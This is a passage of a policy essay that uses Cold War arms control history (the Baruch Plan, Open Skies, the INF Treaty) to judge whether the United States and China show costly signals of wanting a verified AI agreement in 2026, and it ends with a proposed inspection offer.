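We know from the archives when Stalin ordered the crash programme and how closely he supervised the diplomacy. According to Holloway's Wilson Center account, Stalin told Molotov on 9 November 1946 to keep atomic inspection separate from the inspection of other arms, because atomic control would be permanent and control of other arms temporary. An optimist might cite this as a sign that he had thought seriously about how control would work. However, he was approving the wording of a public proposal, and he did not say in the cable that he would let inspectors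 see the bomb project.

A later directive, from November 1948, suggests that his government had not become more flexible about limits on production. The directive, included in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, instructed Soviet delegates to respond to proposed quotas for atomic production by saying that quotas were useless unless states also prohibited atomic weapons.

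Forty years after the talks, Gromyko recalled that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That recollection is better evidence of Soviet intentions than anything Gromyko said in 1946. He had presented the Soviet plan for a ban, and he was now implying that his government would not have kept to it. People seldom invent memories that make their past work look insincere. But his remark does not show what Stalin would have done if he had expected the Americans to disarm.

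Larson (2000) is more hopeful about the Cold War as a whole. *Anatomy of Mistrust* argues that American and Soviet leaders often had complementary goals but missed numerous chances to control the arms race because neither side trusted the other. If so, officials probably mistook some willing rivals for unwilling ones. That may be right about later leaders, but it fits the atomic talks of Stalin's time less well. Mistrust can prevent an agreement only if both sides would otherwise want one, and the Soviet documents contain little evidence that Stalin did.

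### When a refusal is informative

A refusal is strong evidence that a rival is unwilling only if a willing rival would probably have accepted the offer. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance the rival is willing, and that it receives a fair offer that 80% of willing rivals and 5% of unwilling ones would accept. If it refuses, the chance that it is willing falls to 5%. If the offer is so lopsided that only 10% of willing rivals would accept it, and still 5% of unwilling ones, a refusal lowers the chance only to 19%.

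The American offer of 1946 was closer to a lopsided deal, because it set no date for American disarmament. A Soviet government that sincerely wanted international control could have turned it down, so Baruch's supporters were wrong to treat the refusal as proof that no deal was possible, but his critics can't treat it as proof that one was.

The Soviet counter-offers are better evidence. A government that wants a deal but dislikes the terms has good reason to say which terms it would accept. Soviet delegates made some concessions. They offered periodic inspection in 1947, and in the autumn of 1948 they proposed that a ban and a control agreement take effect at the same time, which partly answered the American complaint about the order of steps. But they still insisted on national ownership of atomic plants and on the veto. The counter-offers make it a little more likely that some agreement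 was possible, though none of them required Moscow to make a significant sacrifice before the Americans acted.

In 1949 Fermi and Rabi proposed a joint pledge against the superbomb, but Washington never put the proposal to Moscow. The Soviets therefore never refused it, and an observer who had given Stalin a 20% chance of accepting had no reason to change that estimate.

Governments sometimes make offers because they want them refused. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the United States at times proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself. American officials were confident that Moscow would refuse and leave them with the "moral high ground". McDonnell (2023) warns in *Working with the Adversary* that the chance to blame an opponent publicly has often been tempting enough to ruin a promising negotiation.

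One of McDonnell's cases is Open Skies, President Eisenhower's proposal of 21 July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviets definitively rejected it two weeks later. The terms were formally equal, but the Soviet Union had more to lose because it kept much more of its territory and industry secret. It could therefore have refused even if it wanted to avoid war.

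### Why a willing rival may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain refusals of this kind. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to build fewer. By allowing inspections, a government can remove the fear of secret cheating that people usually assume prevents such deals. Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so often refuse to allow them.

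Their answer is the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state decides whether to build new weapons while the other watches. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is that monitoring must make cheating unattractive. In simplified form:

*chance that cheating comes to light × value of keeping the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating*

The second requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather use what it learns to attack or arm than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. Suppose inspectors need a 70% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance of catching one would also show their government where to aim its missiles. No arrangement would then satisfy both states, even if both preferred a deal to an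 arms race.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The watching state could demand near-perfect monitoring, and the other would have no reason to object.

Secrecy is also weak evidence that a state is hiding a violation. In the model, a state without an agreement keeps inspectors out to avoid giving its rival an advantage in a conflict, even when everyone already knows that it is arming.

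Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that could have verified limits on land and air forces. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had fallen, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried that France would stop believing Britain could protect it from Germany. Britain was hiding weakness rather than a secret build-up, and it had already accepted limits on its battleships, which other countries could check without inspectors.

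The United States badly misread such a refusal by Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office had also concealed weapons, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime's internal security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

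Iraq had concealed weapons work for years after the Gulf War and planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it was not simply a willing partner whom the Americans misunderstood. Its obstruction was still weak evidence that it had weapons in 2003, because Saddam would have obstructed the inspectors even if it had none.

The Soviet Union had similar reasons for refusing. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow's main concern was military, because access to Soviet territory could reveal targets for an American strike. The paper also mentioned that Soviet leaders objected to an outside authority they could not control. Americans felt some of the same reluctance. A 1951 CIA estimate observed that thorough inspection would make it harder for Moscow to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets.

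In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in Antarctica, which suggests that it did not object to inspection on principle. But it had no military secrets to protect there, so its agreement revealed very little about whether it would admit inspectors to a missile factory.

A government that is cheating can also refuse inspections by saying that it fears spies. One way to test the claim is to offer an inspection that exposes fewer of its secrets. A government that really fears espionage should become more willing to accept, while one that is hiding a violation will look for another objection. Negotiators tried something similar in the 1980s.

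### What had changed by the 1980s

The Soviet Union accepted real limits on its arsenal in the 1970s, but satellites could check those limits without inspectors. It came closest to accepting inspectors in a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which provided for American observers at some large blasts but did not take effect until 1990. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union first agreed to inspections on its own territory in the late 1980s.

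The talks that produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty show the change most clearly. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. Then American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see if they had the same access, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Some of them called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory.

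Engineers helped to reduce the risk. The treaty would ban the Soviet SS-20 but allow the SS-25, which had the same first stage and came from the same plant. The Americans designed a sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage of a missile inside its canister. It would identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of a permitted one.

Soviet leaders were also reconsidering the risks of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army but do little to change the balance of power. The following month, the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Stockholm that let foreign inspectors check military exercises on its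 territory.

By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, which was more than the Americans wanted. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were probably bluffs. Soviet actions under the treaty were much better evidence that the government was willing to make a deal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors watch the gate of a missile plant. A government that intended to keep the missiles would have been very unlikely to do either.

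The test moratorium is harder to interpret. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, saying that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests and would lose little by pausing. That suspicion was reasonable at first. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, extended the moratorium several times, until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. In 1986 the Soviet authorities also let private American seismologists set up instruments near their main test site in Kazakhstan.

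Each extension made the pause harder to explain as a publicity stunt, because it further delayed the Soviet weapons programme. The pause was still weaker evidence than destroying missiles, since a government can resume testing whenever it likes. The Soviet Union had done so after an earlier moratorium. It announced a conditional halt in March 1958, both sides hurried to finish more tests before the halt became firm that autumn, and Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

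Gorbachev gave other signs at home. In December 1986 he let Sakharov, by then a dissident, return from internal exile. He also loosened censorship and restrictions on emigration. Reforms like these are indirect evidence about foreign policy, but a leader can make them without giving a rival any military advantage.

The difference between Stalin and Gorbachev explains part of the change, but their circumstances were also very different. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, and an inspector who found its few key plants could have shown the Americans how to stop it from building any. Forty years later it had thousands of warheads and could be more open, because no inspection of a missile factory could have left it defenceless.

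Soviet interests had changed too, beginning well before Gorbachev. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, traces the arms control treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s partly to dangers that both superpowers wanted to contain. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev concluded that confrontation was no longer worth pursuing, and the test ban of 1963 followed. Both governments also feared that West Germany and other countries would build nuclear weapons. In late 1966 Moscow stopped demanding treaty language that would explicitly forbid NATO's arrangements for sharing American nuclear weapons. This concession removed a major obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

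Gorbachev's behaviour can't show what Stalin would have done with a better offer. Even a willing Soviet government would have found it much more dangerous to admit inspectors in 1946 than in 1986. Stalin did not risk or give up anything to show he wanted a deal, which is some evidence that he was unwilling, but weaker evidence than the same behaviour would have been in 1986.

### Signs ranked by how much they reveal

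From most to least revealing:

1. The rival destroys valuable weapons or equipment and lets others check, as the Soviet Union did under the 1987 missile treaty.
2. It admits inspectors to places where it has real secrets to protect.
3. It stops an important programme for a long time while its competitor continues. This reveals less if it can easily start again.
4. It gives up a demand it has long insisted on, as Moscow did over NATO's nuclear sharing in 1966.
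5. It accepts inspection where it has nothing to hide, as in Antarctica.
6. It calls for a ban, joins a commission or agrees to talks.
7. It refuses a lopsided offer. This counts very slightly against a deal, because most willing rivals would refuse too.

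## Whether the United States and China show signs of wanting an AI agreement

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, including when their leaders met in September and November. Nearly everything they agreed to ranks near the bottom of the list of signs above, alongside calls for a ban and agreements to talk. Neither government has announced that it will halt an important AI project or admit the other's inspectors to a data centre.

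The name of the Trump administration's new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing can make the talks sound more ambitious than they are, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The talks therefore cover ordinary AI risks as well as the far more capable systems that campaigners want to ban.

### The talks of 2026

In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful AI models. He did not think they would be talking if China were ahead. He wanted to put American best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

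The July talks revealed a dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026), while one American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones.

AI came up again at trade consultations in September, where the exchanges were "candid, in-depth and constructive," according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super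 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A few days later, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway," according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the modest cooperation that RAND recommended, and it may well prevent accidents. But it is little evidence of whether either government would accept limits, because a country that intended to race would also want to hear about a rival's accident.

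Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention a military agreement. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to other weapons would be worthwhile, but neither side has described a way to check whether an officer or a program made a decision.

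### What the two governments have paid

In *Decoding Intentions* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner sort costly signals in AI into four kinds, according to when the sender bears the cost. The last column below applies these kinds to recent acts.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples in the study | Nearest acts by the two governments |
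|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies | Statements about human control |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration rules, testing facilities | China's registration rules for AI services |
| Instalment costs | Over the following years | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | None announced between the two |
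| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn them back | More interpretable models, work on standards | Exchanges on testing, if they lead to investment |

Instalment costs matter most for a treaty, because a government that accepts continuing verification keeps bearing them for as long as it keeps its word. Neither the United States nor China has offered such verification. Both have relied on public statements, but Chinese voters cannot remove Xi for going back on his, and Trump has changed his position on chip sales with few consequences.

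Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. These rules burden companies, but the Communist Party would want to control what chatbots tell people even if it had no interest in a treaty. So the rules are better evidence that Beijing could enforce an agreement on its own companies than that it wants one.

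### What China has proposed

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. An action plan published the same day called for common standards, risk assessment and help for developing countries. That September a Chinese government framework on AI safety listed loss of human control among the dangers. Xi raised the subject himself at the Shenzhen meeting.

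In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. American companies had already made similar promises. No foreign government can check whether the Chinese developers have kept theirs.

China has said much less about verification. Its 2025 action plan did not propose that countries inspect each other's data centres. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It has also long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger nuclear arsenals before it takes part in arms control. Chinese officials could similarly argue that the United States should cut its larger stock of AI chips before China accepts limits.

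Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. This is weak evidence that neither wants an agreement, since signing would have committed them to little. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) noted that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The evidence is even weaker for China, because it had signed a similar statement in Paris in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign.

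### What the United States has done

American policy has been openly competitive. The administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*, and two months later a senior official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

Trump repeated the point to Asia-Pacific leaders on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good", admitted it had some bad elements, and said he would not allow regulation to stifle it. Reports disagree about one word, with IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) saying he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) saying he opposed "globalist" regulation. The second version would leave more room for a deal between two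 governments. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presented the speech as a rejection of global rules.

Trump's hostility is probably more informative than Xi's friendliness, because a leader who wants a deal gains little by telling the other side he will not accept limits. But Trump was also speaking to American investors and companies, and he has often reversed himself in negotiations.

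The administration has also restricted China's access to chips. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting American computing power through third countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China must now identify who uses their chips, and exporters need additional licences to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule took effect immediately. In October, the administration had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

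These acts reduce American companies' sales, but a government's willingness to accept such losses can be evidence either for or against its wanting a deal. Washington accepted them to keep its lead, which makes its determination to stay ahead more believable.

The administration's main safety measure is domestic. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The audits could eventually give American negotiators some practice in checking AI companies. But the accord places no obligations on China and gives it no access to the results, so Chinese officials have little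 reason to see it as a step towards an agreement.

### What American companies have proposed

The companies' leaders have gone further than their government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them as safeguards improve. The Next Web described their plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

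A 90-day wait would be a real sacrifice if Congress imposed it, since it could use up as much as half of the six-month American lead that the MIRI drafters cite. Until Congress passes a law, these are only proposals about what other people should do. Amodei opposes a general pause and has long supported strict controls on chip exports to China, which Chinese officials will have noticed. His plan is not a hidden message from the White House either, since David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dismissed it as "regulatory capture".

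CSET warns that AI companies may have interests that conflict with their governments'. A Chinese official could therefore overestimate American interest in a treaty by reading what Altman or Amodei say. An American official could likewise treat every act of a Chinese company as state policy, although Chinese companies have less freedom to contradict their government than American ones.

### How each side looks from the other capital

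In Washington, supporters of export controls think they protect an American lead that China could otherwise close by buying chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200 chips, an older type of Nvidia processor, would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Supporters therefore think that easing the controls would help China catch up without making anyone safer. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead.

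A Chinese spokesperson called the November rule economic coercion that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Much of this language is routine, and the ministry had made nearly the same complaint about an earlier tightening in June, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). But China's resentment of the controls may still be sincere, and Bessent's remark in May gave it a reason to think that Washington saw the talks as a way to spread American rules from a position of strength.

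China's actions were milder than its words. Xi met Trump three days after the new rule, and the two agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls "strategic stability". When the United States barred Chinese AI from federal agencies in October, the commerce ministry objected but also urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing had cut off nuclear talks in 2024 over a dispute about Taiwan, and it could have done the same with the AI talks. Its patience may have had more to do with trade, since the two countries had a fragile tariff truce to protect. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs would test that truce.

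American officials have their own reasons to distrust Chinese calls for cooperation. China is behind in chips and would gain from slowing the leader, and an organisation based in Shanghai would give it more influence over the rules. Some officials conclude that the calls are a tactic, but they could still be sincere, because a government that expects to lose a race has a real interest in limiting it. Washington should worry more about whether China would keep the agreement once it had caught up.

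### Why the compute gap complicates an offer

The difference in computing capacity between the two countries is large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has as much capacity as 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts that at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

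China is unlikely to close the gap soon by making its own chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it in usable form as Huawei in 2028. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte, which implies that Huawei's chips would provide about one hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia's. Bessent says that the H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and that China has ordered few of them while it tries to develop its own supply.

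Calls to "freeze" AI can mean several things, and the gap affects each of them differently.

| Rule | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds computing capacity | Keeps its full lead | Must cancel its expansion and stay far behind |
| Nobody trains a model with more computation than the largest so far | Stops at its current level | May continue until it reaches the American level |
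| Nobody trains a model above a low common limit | Gives up most of the benefit of its lead in training | Also has to stop its largest projects |

Beijing could easily see the first rule as another Baruch Plan. China would have to give up planned growth, including an expansion of about three-quarters at Horinger by early 2028, while the United States kept data centres it had already built. If inspections started with a survey of every Chinese chip, and Washington promised to relax export controls only once it was satisfied, Chinese officials could make almost the same complaint that Wallace made about the two cards.

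The low common limit is fairer than it looks. By a rough calculation, Horinger could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit on training in four to nine hours, and Colossus 2 could reach it in well under one hour. Both countries would have far more capacity than they were allowed to use for any single training run, so the gap between them would matter much less for training. It would still matter for running existing models, since the United States could operate many more copies. The United States would also give up more under the low limit, which makes it harder to win support for in Washington.

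Accepting a bad deal would put China's government in much less danger than it would have put Stalin's in 1946, because China already has nuclear weapons and capable AI companies. China could still reasonably refuse a freeze on capacity, and its refusal would show very little about whether it would accept a fairer agreement.

### The best case that China is open to a deal, and the best case that it is not

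An optimist would start with China's interests. The Communist Party tries to control every source of power in China, and it has at least as much to fear as any American president from an AI system that nobody can control. China also faces years of inferior chips, so it would gain from rules that applied to both sides. The state already supervises China's AI companies. Xi has kept asking for cooperation, and in the autumn of 2026 he continued the talks through two new rounds of American restrictions. China has not made larger concessions, but that is weak evidence that it does not want an agreement, because the United States has never proposed a mutual limit for it to accept or refuse.

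A pessimist would reply that China has given up almost nothing to earn its reputation as the more cooperative power. Its statements win goodwill, especially in countries that dislike American dominance, and nobody will ask it to act on them as long as Trump rejects regulation. Meanwhile, China is investing heavily in AI. In August 2025 its government set a target for AI agents and devices to be in use across 90% of the relevant parts of the economy by 2030, and in Shenzhen Xi called AI an engine of growth. Beijing may want common safety standards, a larger role in writing them and fewer export controls, but no limits on its own most advanced models. Its long resistance to nuclear inspection suggests that it would find a verified limit on AI especially hard to accept.

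The evidence does not strongly favour either case. Most of China's behaviour is consistent with a government that wants an agreement, but also with one that does not and whose rival has spared it from having to choose. The evidence about the current American government is clearer and points against a deal. Trump has said he opposes strong limits, and his administration has made sacrifices to preserve the American lead.

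### An offer that would reveal something

The quickest way to learn more would be to make China an offer that it would probably accept if it wanted an agreement and refuse if it did not. The offer below applies lessons from the earlier episodes.

1. Washington makes the offer privately, so that neither side is tempted to play for publicity.
2. Each country names three data centres where its leading developers train their largest models. For six months no training run at those sites may exceed a common limit, set low enough that both countries have to stop something they value.
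3. Each side installs sealed instruments at the other's three sites. These record power use and traffic between chips, but not the contents of a model.
4. The United States adds no new chip restrictions during the six months. The offer states on what date, and after what results, it will relax specified existing ones.
5. Either side may leave at the end and remove its instruments.

The fixed date addresses Wallace's objection to Baruch's plan, and the common limit avoids locking in the American lead. If inspections were restricted to three sites, China would not have to hand over a complete list of targets. But China would need to have real secrets at those sites, because access to an unimportant data centre would be as uninformative as the Soviet agreement to inspections in Antarctica. Engineers from both countries would first have to show that the instruments could detect a large training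 run without exposing the model, as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory detected a banned missile.

The fourth step is the hardest to get right. China needs some compensation for accepting limits while it is behind, but if the reward is too generous, an unwilling government would accept just to collect it. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is willing. If 70% of willing governments and 10% of unwilling ones would accept, acceptance raises that estimate to about 64% and refusal lowers it to about 8%. If extra chips lead 90% of willing governments and 40% of unwilling ones to accept, acceptance raises the estimate only to 36%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Washington should offer modest relief and keep any additional chips at monitored sites.

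Acceptance would not prove good faith, since China could move the forbidden work to an undeclared data centre. Its behaviour during the six months would reveal more than its signature. A partial refusal could also be informative. It would be encouraging if Beijing objected to the instruments because it feared espionage and then accepted a version that recorded less. If it demanded that the United States lift every export control before any inspection began, it would be asking for American concessions first, as Gromyko did.

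China could make the same offer and learn just as much from the American response, which at present might be a refusal. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Congress could also make it harder for a president to promise the fourth step, relaxing export controls by a set date. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, so a president might be unable to keep that promise.

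Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Most of the issues left unresolved in Shenzhen concern tariffs.
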